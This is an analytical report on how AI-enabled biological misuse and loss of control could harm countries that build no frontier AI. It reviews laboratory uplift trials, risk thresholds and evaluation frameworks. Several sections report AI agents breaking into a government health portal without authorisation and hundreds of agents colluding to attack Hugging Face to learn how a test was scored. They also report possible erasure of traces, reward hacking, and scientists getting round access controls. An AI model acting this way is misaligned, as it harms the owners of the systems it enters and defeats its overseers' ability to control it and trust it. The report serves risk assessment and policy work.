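An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a one-in-two chance of producing a workable plan, one in five of getting the materials, one in 20 of succeeding in the laboratory and one in two of releasing the agent effectively. The overall chance is then one in 400. If AI guaranteed a workable plan, that chance would only double, to one in 200. AI could raise it much further only by helping with the later stages, above all the laboratory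 work, where failure is most likely.

Biological design tools are a different kind of AI from chatbots and the agents built on them. These tools are trained on the sequences or structures of genes and proteins, and they generate designs for new molecules with properties the user requests. A novice can do little with such a design, because someone must make and test the molecule. A trained scientist can do more, and might in principle produce something worse than anything found in nature. Design tools therefore mostly increase the damage a skilled group could do, while chatbots mostly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack.

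The line between language models and specialised biological tools is getting harder to draw. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions Biomni, which uses the company's Claude models to speed up the analysis of biological data and automate the design of experiments. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) describes a case presented by a researcher named Akogo, who prompted an agent called Moremi Bio, without safety guardrails, to design toxic substances. He concluded that language models have significant potential for misuse. Turning such a design into a weapon would still take much more work.

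### The largest laboratory trial so far

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on laboratory skill. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

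The participants received goals but no instructions. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed them.

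The trial had only nine successes in all, so chance could easily have hidden a real effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it.

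The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Three separate gains of that size would almost triple the chance of completing three tasks, but the model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32, and both intervals include no effect.

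AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where about 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. The gap in success rates is statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks. It did less well at assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn laboratory technique better by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less useful, while the other group grew more confident that it would have helped them.

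Specialists had expected AI to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the result. The median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40% respectively.

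The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. Such a small change is reasonable even though the results were surprising, because the trial covered only one stage of an attack and one kind of attacker. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%.

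It is hard to know how far the trial's result applies to a real attempt. Hong and colleagues made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and not requiring anyone to join the tasks into one project. But participants could work only four hours a day and could not ask another person for help, and a determined attacker might take much longer than eight weeks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect, and recommends running one every six months. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public, so the best laboratory evidence comes from models that are more than a year old.

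### Better than virologists on paper

Developers and safety researchers had good reasons to expect a larger effect. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do. In Anthropic's own trials, novices with Claude did notably better at tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Those results contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection in 2025.

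*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with only eight to ten participants. Its own study had 57 novices, who worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but this comparison may favour the novices, who had "ample time" while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

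AI can produce a fourfold gain on computer-based tests without a clear gain in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues scored answers, while Hong and colleagues tested cells, DNA and virus samples. A novice who fails to recognise a wrong answer in the laboratory may lose days of work, rather than a mark on a test. Experts also write the test questions in technical language, so a high score mainly indicates how useful a model's answers are to someone who already knows what to ask. In the invented example above, AI has greatly improved the plan but only slightly improved the laboratory work.

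Developers have to decide whether they can rule out a dangerous effect, whereas scientists running a trial look for an effect too large to be chance. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its 2025 models tested well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so the company aimed its safeguards mostly at novices who might try to recreate known weapons. The company says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, so it released recent ones, notably Claude Fable 5, with tighter limits on biology. It describes this as a precaution taken under uncertainty, which is a weaker claim than saying the new models have made an attack easier.

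### Scientists who evaded the restrictions

Tests and trials cannot show who uses these models for dangerous biology. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases from its own records in which working scientists got around controls meant to block users in countries where it does not offer its service.

| Research | Help from Claude | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Editing of research documents | Blocked an earlier grant application, but a reseller then sent sensitive questions to other models |
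| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Weeks of help with study design, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Immune evasion by orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete draft of a grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Optimising venom toxins, with painkillers and other drugs as the stated goal | A catalogue of toxins and software to generate variants | Largely did not block it |
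| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Computational work, and progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague | Largely did not block it |

Only the two toxin cases involve computational design of new molecules. Anthropic built its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons of mass harm, so it let most of that work through. The same research could lead to a medicine or a poison, and the text of a request alone is often not enough for a filter to identify which one the user wants.

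Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, or that an attack is imminent. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its account. The company also has an interest in these cases, because they support its argument for giving advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

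These cases are consistent with the Boston trial. The scientists had training that the novices lacked, and some had access to specialised laboratories, so even a modest saving of time could help them. It is hard to say how much Claude added. Anthropic judges that the uplift in the bird flu case was limited and mostly clerical. A laboratory trial with experts would give better evidence, and GovAI's post urges researchers to start piloting designs for one. Until such a trial is done, weak results for novices provide little reassurance about skilled groups.

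A country that builds no frontier AI could be harmed by laboratory accidents as well as attacks. If AI speeds up research that makes pathogens more dangerous, laboratories can run more experiments that could go wrong, and a virus that escapes by accident can spread as far as one released on purpose.

The usual response to such cases is to restrict access. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes a former US defence official, Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who wants to limit AI tools capable of this work to trusted researchers. Under such a rule, microbiologists in Dhaka or Dakar would have to convince a foreign company that they and their institutions are legitimate, which would probably be harder for them than for staff at a well-known American university.

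### An attack prepared abroad

If someone makes a contagious pathogen abroad, a country's exposure depends on flights, borders and trade rather than on its own use of AI. Any warning it gets depends on whether the country where the outbreak began detects and reports the disease.

Bird flu viruses like the one in Anthropic's case have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, and people have almost no immunity to them. These viruses do not yet spread efficiently from person to person, but a version that did would threaten every country.

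Chikungunya would affect some countries much more than others because it spreads only where the mosquitoes that carry it live, which is mostly in warm countries. Brazil, India and Kenya have all had natural outbreaks. A deliberate release would therefore do more harm in Recife or Mombasa than in Oslo, and Anthropic notes that it would be difficult to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

That difficulty is greatest where health officials are already busy with other diseases. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, most of them infectious diseases. An engineered outbreak might at first look like one more of these, and the confusion would give it time to spread.

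### An attack prepared locally

Ireri and colleagues also consider how local conditions could help an attacker. Conflict zones have many potential attackers and few working institutions to stop them. Weak oversight could let such people gain dangerous capabilities without anyone stepping in, and a shortage of sensors could mean that a release isn't detected until casualties mount. A model's safeguards may also fail in some languages. The researchers present these possibilities as a guide to what evaluators should test. They do not show that any African armed group has tried to use AI in this way.

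The same conditions would also hinder an attacker. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and laboratories need it as much as clinics do. In the Boston trial, participants had a stocked laboratory, free materials and eight weeks, yet 94% failed to complete the core tasks. A militia with no trained biologist and frequent power cuts would probably do worse, and it would also have guns and explosives, which need far less skill.

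Weak oversight and scarce laboratories often go together, so their effects on local risk partly cancel out. The risk is probably highest where laboratories and skills are plentiful but oversight is poor. India, Brazil and South Africa all have biotechnology companies and many trained biologists, so scarcity protects them much less than it protects South Sudan. Their risk depends on how well each government supervises its laboratories. Ireri and colleagues write only about Africa, and comparable analyses of local risk in Asia or Latin America are hard to find.

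A local attack could be a national disaster without becoming a pandemic. Ireri and colleagues count an event as critical harm if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs a country 5% of its annual GDP. A toxin that never spread beyond one city might meet that threshold in a small country, although it would fall far short of a catastrophe by Chin's definition. But they call such harm a severe AI risk only if it would not have happened without frontier AI. The laboratory evidence so far gives little support for the claim that AI would make that difference for novices. It is more plausible that AI would make the difference for a trained group that used it to design something the group could not have designed alone, but no public case demonstrates this.

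### How long developers' safeguards protect anyone

Refusals, filters and account bans work only while a model stays on servers that its developer controls. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. If a company released a closed model in January that could give dangerous help with biology, but blocked that use, anyone might be able to download a model of similar general ability by about May. Users can remove such a model's refusals, so an attacker would no longer need the company's model.

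The estimate measures general ability, so the delay in biology may be longer or shorter. The developer of an open-weight model can leave dangerous material out of its training data, though a model that reasons well may make up for some of what is missing. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, which would stop some lone attackers but few governments or well-funded groups.

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, may help keep the delay short. In February 2026, Anthropic first accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, and it has since attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories based in China. It also reports from its own research that a distilled model can help users achieve dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied conversations contain little biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.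 Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so independent tests of these claims would be valuable.

Safeguards can also fail before an open-weight model catches up. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the reseller's accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. The same report describes a surveillance case from Mali that also shows the limits of a ban. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on locally installed models, so the ban did not affect it.

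A four-month delay also makes it risky to wait for proof. The Boston trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. If the delay was about the same then, open-weight models had roughly caught up with the models in the trial before outsiders could read the results. If the trial had found a large effect, governments would have learned of it after the developers' safeguards were no longer much of an obstacle. GovAI's post advises AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. Health ministries have even more reason to start early, because they cannot train laboratory staff and prepare hospitals in four months.

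## How loss of control could harm a country that builds no frontier AI

Loss of control can start with an ordinary request, whereas an engineered outbreak starts with someone who wants to cause one or with an accident in a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal without being asked to. OpenAI took almost two months to notice, and the government didn't know until the company told it.

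Australia's experience suggests how much a rich government without a frontier AI developer finds out, and a poorer government is unlikely to find out more.

### How a system comes to pursue the wrong thing

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that it scores better on a measure of success. The measure has to be something a computer can calculate, so it is usually a stand-in for what the developers want. Ireri and colleagues describe three kinds of failure that can result.

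Reward hacking means getting a higher score by exploiting a loophole in how performance is measured. Suppose a phone company trains an agent to handle complaints and scores it by the share it closes within a day. An agent that solves the problems closes 70%, because some take longer, while one that simply marks every complaint as resolved closes 100%. Training favours the second behaviour because the score doesn't measure whether customers' problems were solved.

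Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the measure is sound, because the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same score during training. If a game always puts a coin at the right-hand end of the level, a program rewarded for reaching the coin may learn to run right instead. The mistake would not show in its training scores, since running right always reached the coin. When someone moves the coin, the program runs past it as skilfully as before.

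Systems also fail under distributional shift, when the conditions they work in differ from their training data. A health chatbot trained mostly on English might recognise the warning signs of a dangerous pregnancy in an English message but miss them in one that mixes English and Hausa. Here the chatbot has become less capable, unlike the game program, which stayed capable but pursued the wrong goal. Unfamiliar conditions can also expose the other two kinds of failure, since the game program seemed to work perfectly until somebody moved the coin.

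None of this is loss of control yet, because a manager who reads a few of the closed complaints will spot the problem and can switch the agent off. The danger is greater when an agent can act on other people's computers and nobody checks what it does there.

### What Australia learned, and when

The portal gives researchers aggregate statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It opened public and non-public files, read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way to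 regain access.

| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on record by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the security flaw | 88 |
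| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement reaches the Australian public | 97 |

The usual figure for OpenAI's delay is 84 days, as in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. That count starts from 18 June, the date in the United States when the agent got in. In Australian time, the delay is 83 days.

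OpenAI knew about the breach for about a month before it told the Australian government. The company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later apologised and admitted that it should have notified the government more promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

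Another incident contributed a lot to the discovery. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

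OpenAI then searched the records of billions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour and found the Medicare access. Australia might still not know about that access if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion into its own systems.

### What a weaker state would have learned

Suppose the agent had instead entered a statistics portal run by the health ministry of Malawi or Bolivia. Even if the ministry had no monitoring, the outcome would at first have been the same as in Australia. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's own monitoring missed the access completely, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

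Either government would then have had to wait for OpenAI to reach its case. NDTV's *OpenAI Bots Access US Census Data, Company Alerts Dozens Of Organisations* reports that OpenAI expects its review to take months and, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, is prioritising cases by severity. A case involving a few files on a small country's statistics site would probably not be among the first reviewed.

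OpenAI sent the email to an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security flaws. Staff check that inbox daily but took almost 36 hours to find the message. They then had a round-the-clock operations centre and a team of penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, to help confirm the flaw. A ministry without such staff might have no such address, or might mistake an unexpected message about a flaw on its server for a scam.

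Slow handling also gives other attackers time to act. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* does not give a source for the figure, so it needs some caution. But if it is even roughly right, the email about Medicare went unread for longer than an attacker would have needed.

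Australia's diplomatic weight helped it less at the start than it did later. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Altman in early September, about a week before the email arrived, but the government received no formal notice from the meeting. Later, Albanese complained to Altman directly, and OpenAI apologised publicly within a week of the announcement. A small state with few users and no seat at the main AI summits would have had much less bargaining power.

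A government without forensic investigators would also have had to take OpenAI's word that no personal data was involved. Australia brought in its signals intelligence agency to help with a forensic investigation, and even its first public account was incomplete. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles describes the activity on three other Australian sites as apparently "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

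The weaker state would most likely have received a similar email at about the same time or later, and taken longer to understand it. Its citizens might never have heard about it. OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations, including governments and universities, about the behaviour of its agents, but has named few of them publicly. Deschide.md's *Boţii OpenAI au intervenit neautorizat pe site-urile mai multor agenţii guvernamentale* reports that many asked the company not to give details, and that OpenAI lets each one decide whether and when to go public. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies still choose for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Some of the unnamed organisations may well be in Africa, Asia or Latin America, so the lack of a well-known case from those regions is poor evidence that none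 has occurred there.

### Is there an African form of misalignment?

A weaker state would have had more trouble dealing with the incident, but AI systems do not necessarily go wrong differently there. Ireri and colleagues conclude that misalignment has no distinctively African form.

Ireri and colleagues reach this conclusion by examining each part of training separately. The mathematics that adjusts a model's parameters is the same everywhere, so reward hacking is too. Developers and users in Africa rely on the same model architectures as everyone else, with the same built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, which can lead to goal misgeneralisation. Data is the harder case, because African languages, values and living conditions differ from those that dominate most datasets. Ireri and colleagues argue that every real dataset is a partial sample of human behaviour,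 and that a model that fails when moved from one sample to another has an ordinary generalisation problem. In their view, further training on local data changes which behaviour the model learns but does not add a new way to fail.

They do think African conditions can expose failures that testers elsewhere would miss. Their examples are languages with little digital text and sudden shortages of data or resources.

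The first half of this argument is nearly true by definition. Sorting misalignment by its mathematical cause rules out a form specific to any one place, so the same reasoning would apply to Bolivia or Finland. It is still useful in practice because it implies that a developer who fixes one of these faults in training also fixes it for African users.

Ireri and colleagues argue for the claim about exposure but do not test it, and it could be wrong. Researchers could test it with a simple experiment in which they give one agent the same tasks in English and in Amharic, over a steady connection and over one that keeps dropping, and count how often it takes an action that its instructions forbid. Similar counts in all versions would be evidence against the claim, at least for that agent.

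Their own illustration does not help much because it describes misuse, where the harmful purpose is a person's. They imagine a model whose safety training fails in some languages, so that someone could use it to design a toxic agent in a region with little oversight.

The Medicare case fits the argument that the risk is universal better than the argument that some countries are more exposed to it. The agent misbehaved during routine research on a rich country's public website, without a rare language or a power cut to trigger it. The age of the portal may have mattered, since it was a legacy system and the minister responsible has asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform. In disaster planners' terms, the hazard is the same for everyone, but governments that cannot afford to replace old systems may be more vulnerable to it, wherever they are and whatever language their citizens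 speak.

### When a service misbehaves or disappears

A country can also be harmed through AI services it has chosen to use. For example, The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites* reports that OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites. The users had agreed to let the company train models on their data, but OpenAI conceded that this was not a proper use of it. The company did not say whether any of the images showed real people. A user in Jakarta or Lima who had given the same permission would have had no obvious way to find out whether their own images were leaked.

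The harm could be larger where a government lets an AI agent make consequential decisions. For example, a customs service might use an agent to clear imports and judge it by speed. The agent might learn to approve incomplete declarations, as the complaints agent learned to close files. In a country that collects much of its tax at the border, auditors might notice only after months of lost revenue. Officials could still stop the agent once they knew, so this would be a costly malfunction rather than a full loss of control, unless staff had by then forgotten how to clear goods without it.

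Withdrawing a model could harm the customs service even if it is the right decision for everyone else. A developer that finds its model breaking into other people's systems ought to suspend it quickly, but the service's AI system would then suddenly stop working for reasons unrelated to customs.

The severity of the harm depends on how many services rely on the same model. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five public services has a 1% chance of losing its model in a given month. The chance of all five failing together is one in 100 if they share one model, but one in ten billion (0.01⁵) if they use five models that fail independently. Officials may not know which case applies to them, because contractors and donors often choose the model.

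Little of this has happened so far. The leaked images are a real but small case of a service misbehaving, and it is hard to find a ministry that has lost an essential service because a developer lost control of a model. Low adoption currently protects many poorer countries. If African governments meet the goals of their AI strategies, that protection will shrink unless they keep staff and procedures that can do the work without AI and include terms on withdrawal in their contracts.

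### Control lost on a scale that spares no country

For the most serious forecasts to come true, an agent would have to break rules, keep running on computers its operators could not reach after they wanted it to stop, and be able to do great damage from there. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence for some of these steps.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An agent enters outside systems without permission | Observed in Australia and at Hugging Face |
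| Many agents act together without instructions to do so | Observed at Hugging Face |
| The developer does not know at the time | Observed in the Medicare case |
| An agent keeps its access after the task ends | OpenAI found no evidence of this in the Medicare case |
| People try to shut the agents down and fail | Forecast |
| The agents cause severe harm in many countries | Forecast |

Nobody knew there was an agent to stop in the Medicare incident, so it doesn't show whether people could have stopped it. A later case is more informative. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot from a restricted environment. The alert came within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and the company eventually ended the run, according to The Indian Express. That is much faster than the almost two months for the Medicare access,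 and an agent caught within an hour has little time to establish itself elsewhere. But this is only one case, and a system that was better at avoiding detection would not appear in the company's statistics.

No one can work out the probability of the last two steps from cases like these. Whether they happen depends on how capable future systems become and whether oversight improves as fast, and researchers disagree about both.

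Having few AI systems of its own would not protect a country if a loss of control did happen. Nepal and Honduras depend heavily on remittances, which move through payment networks in other countries. Ports need foreign shipping firms to tell them what is arriving, and many ministries keep their email on servers abroad. A paper land registry would keep working, but the country could still run short of imported fuel and medicine. A government can reduce some of the damage by making sure that hospitals, water systems and basic payments can run for a while without outside networks.

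### Bad engineering, or systems with aims of their own?

Albanese said that the Medicare agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and Marles said it had scaled the fence. Both made it sound like an intruder. A sceptic would say that this language makes sloppy work seem mysterious: OpenAI ran an agent without its normal safeguards, let it reach the open internet, rewarded it for finding answers and did not watch what it did, and the portal was old. On this view, the remedy is better engineering, and talk of machines escaping human control only distracts from the company's responsibility.

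A good deal of evidence supports this. OpenAI says most of the activity it has reviewed involved mundane research tasks. Chetan Arora, who teaches software engineering at Monash University, told The Indian Express that the system should have treated a new attempt after a refusal as a warning sign, but that most monitoring looks for big, obvious spikes. The quick alert in September suggests that monitoring can improve a lot in a few months.

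Sceptics have more trouble explaining how often this happens. NDTV mentions hacks by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All four companies have skilled staff and good reason to avoid the embarrassment, so the fault behind these similar accidents may be hard to avoid with current methods. A sceptic can answer that the companies also share habits, such as testing agents with too much access and too little supervision.

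Part of the disagreement is about the word "aim". For safety purposes, a system has an aim if it keeps steering towards the same result when something gets in its way, whether or not it has feelings or self-awareness. The Medicare agent had an aim in this sense, but OpenAI had given it that aim, and the problem was how the agent pursued it. The Hugging Face agents are better evidence for the other side. If METR is right, hundreds of them targeted the test's scoring, which nobody had asked them to investigate. But reward hacking can also explain this. Training that rewards high scores may well produce agents that look for whatever determines the score, without any plan that extends beyond the test.

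Deliberate concealment would be stronger evidence, but the public record does not establish whether it occurred. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security found attempts to erase traces on Australian sites but could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate.

Testers could narrow the dispute by telling an agent explicitly that a site is off limits and setting the scoring so that breaking in earns nothing. If the agent then stops at the first refusal, the behaviour probably came from the incentives, and developers can correct it. If it keeps trying to get in, or hides its actions even though hiding earns nothing, fixing the test setup will not be enough.

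Much of a health ministry's work is the same on either reading. It has to replace its oldest systems, log who accesses the others, and check the inbox where a developer might send a warning. The law need not settle which reading is right either. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian government is considering an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Such an offence would depend on what the company did, so a court would not have to decide what the model was pursuing.

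The readings differ most over the longer term. If bad engineering fully explains the incidents, the danger should shrink as developers improve their safeguards, and a small country can treat misbehaving agents as another cyber threat. If more capable agents keep finding ways around better safeguards, even a country that uses little AI has a stake in how foreign companies train their models, and it will need allies to have any influence over that training. Governments can track the evidence only if the companies report incidents. Fewer break-ins as agents grow more capable would support the sceptics' view, while continued break-ins despite monitoring like OpenAI's in September would weaken it.

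## Estimating the risks in a country's own terms

To budget for the risk that AI might help someone cause a pandemic, a finance minister needs to know how large a loss would be a disaster for her country, how likely that loss is, and how much a particular measure would reduce the risk. Ireri and colleagues' framework for African countries handles the size of the loss well and its likelihood less well. Little in it is specific to Africa, so a ministry in Bolivia or Nepal could use it too.

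### How large a loss counts as a disaster

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, and OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework both define the harm they are meant to prevent as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most national economies produce less than $200 billion a year, so most countries could lose a full year's output without reaching the financial threshold. Ireri and colleagues instead set the financial threshold at 5% of a country's annual GDP.

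| Country | Annual GDP | A $200 billion loss | 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | 6% of GDP | $180 billion |
| Kenya | $130 billion | About 150% of GDP | $6.5 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | More than 240 times GDP | $41 million |

Britain could cover most of a $200 billion loss from its $175 billion in reserves and borrow the rest. Kenya has about $10 billion in reserves, and Ireri and colleagues think such a loss would put its currency at risk of collapse and probably require a bailout lasting decades. Britain's 5% figure is close to the developers' own threshold, so the rule in effect gives poorer countries a threshold as well suited to them as the existing one is to Britain.

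A lower fixed sum would not solve the problem. California and New York both use $1 billion in their AI laws, which is less than 1% of Kenya's GDP but more than São Tomé and Príncipe produces in a year. Ireri and colleagues chose 5% of GDP because they considered it low enough for a country to recover from and high enough to exclude smaller losses, though they acknowledge that the exact percentage is debatable.

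Their threshold for deaths and grave injuries is thousands of people over several months or hundreds within weeks. They based it on recent African conflicts and political crises. The violence after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election would qualify, since it killed at least 3,000 people in five months. Burundi's 2015 crisis killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 people within a year and would seem not to qualify.

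Unlike the financial threshold, these numbers do not change with the size of the country. Two thousand deaths would be nearly 1% of the population of São Tomé and Príncipe but fewer than one in 100,000 Nigerians. Ireri and colleagues scaled the financial threshold because small countries find it harder to recover from a given loss, and the same is true of deaths. A fixed number also has a justification, since a death matters as much in a large country as in a small one. A ministry could keep the fixed number, add a threshold based on a share of the population, such as 0.1%, and use whichever is lower. For São Tomé and Príncipe, that would be a little over 200 deaths.

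### From a threshold to a pathway

Analysts then have to describe how a loss of that size could happen. The table below applies the framework to an invented country with a GDP of $50 billion.

| Step | What analysts have to establish | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome threshold | How much harm would be critical | A loss of $2.5 billion, or thousands of deaths |
| Hazard | The source of danger | A trained group uses an AI model to help make a flu virus more contagious |
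| Exposure | Where the danger meets people | A crowded port city with daily flights |
| Vulnerability | The weaknesses that let it do harm | Only one laboratory can identify the virus, and its power often fails |
| Amplification | Whether the harm would have stayed below the threshold without frontier AI | The group could not have made the virus without the model |
| Suddenness | Whether the harm comes too fast for the usual response | The city's hospitals are full within six weeks |

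Ireri and colleagues use malaria to show why the hazard alone is a poor guide to risk. In the 1950s and 1960s, the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to eradicate the disease with similar methods everywhere. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the disease affected large areas and public health systems were weak. A ministry that copied the British or American government's assessment of AI risk could make a similar mistake.

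Ireri and colleagues suggest finding pathways by tracing how a past disaster unfolded and asking where frontier AI could have made it much worse. This takes few resources, but it mostly finds larger versions of old disasters, and they acknowledge that their framework does not cover entirely new kinds of harm. That gap is bigger for loss of control than for biological misuse, because there are many past epidemics to study and almost no cases of runaway AI. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), assigning probabilities to known events is only part of the difficulty with frontier AI, because nobody can list all the relevant events.

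### Contributory and gradual harm

The amplification test requires frontier AI to be necessary for the harm. Ireri and colleagues made the test this strict so that scarce resources go where AI matters most, but it leaves out cases that a government should care about. For example, an attack that would have killed 3,000 people without AI might kill 9,000 with it. AI would account for 6,000 of those deaths, yet the attack would fail the test because it would have crossed the threshold without AI.

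A similar problem arises when AI only raises the probability of harm. Suppose a model raises a skilled group's chance of success from 10% to 15%. If the group succeeds, the odds are two to one that it would have succeeded without the model, so AI fails the test even though it increased the risk by half. California's law uses a looser standard, under which a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by estimating the risk without AI and then how much AI adds to it. The added risk is more useful to a ministry than a verdict on whether AI was necessary.

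The suddenness test works well for outbreaks. Ireri and colleagues would exclude 1,000 deaths spread over a decade, which they see as a wider effect of AI on society that calls for other methods. But the test also excludes much of what researchers mean by loss of control. Chin treats the gradual form as a catastrophic risk in its own right. For example, a government might hand its tax assessments to AI systems that lose it 0.5% of GDP each year without anyone noticing. After ten years, the losses would add up to 5% of one year's GDP, although no single year looked like a disaster. By then, the staff who knew how to do the work might have left.

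Ireri and colleagues assume that slow harm is easier to manage and recover from. That is often true, but not when a country loses the ability to reverse course while the harm unfolds. A better test for loss of control would be whether officials are likely to notice the harm and correct it before it becomes permanent.

### Four methods and what they can deliver

Once a pathway has been identified, its probability still has to be estimated. Ireri and colleagues review four methods that could help, but only two produce numerical estimates.

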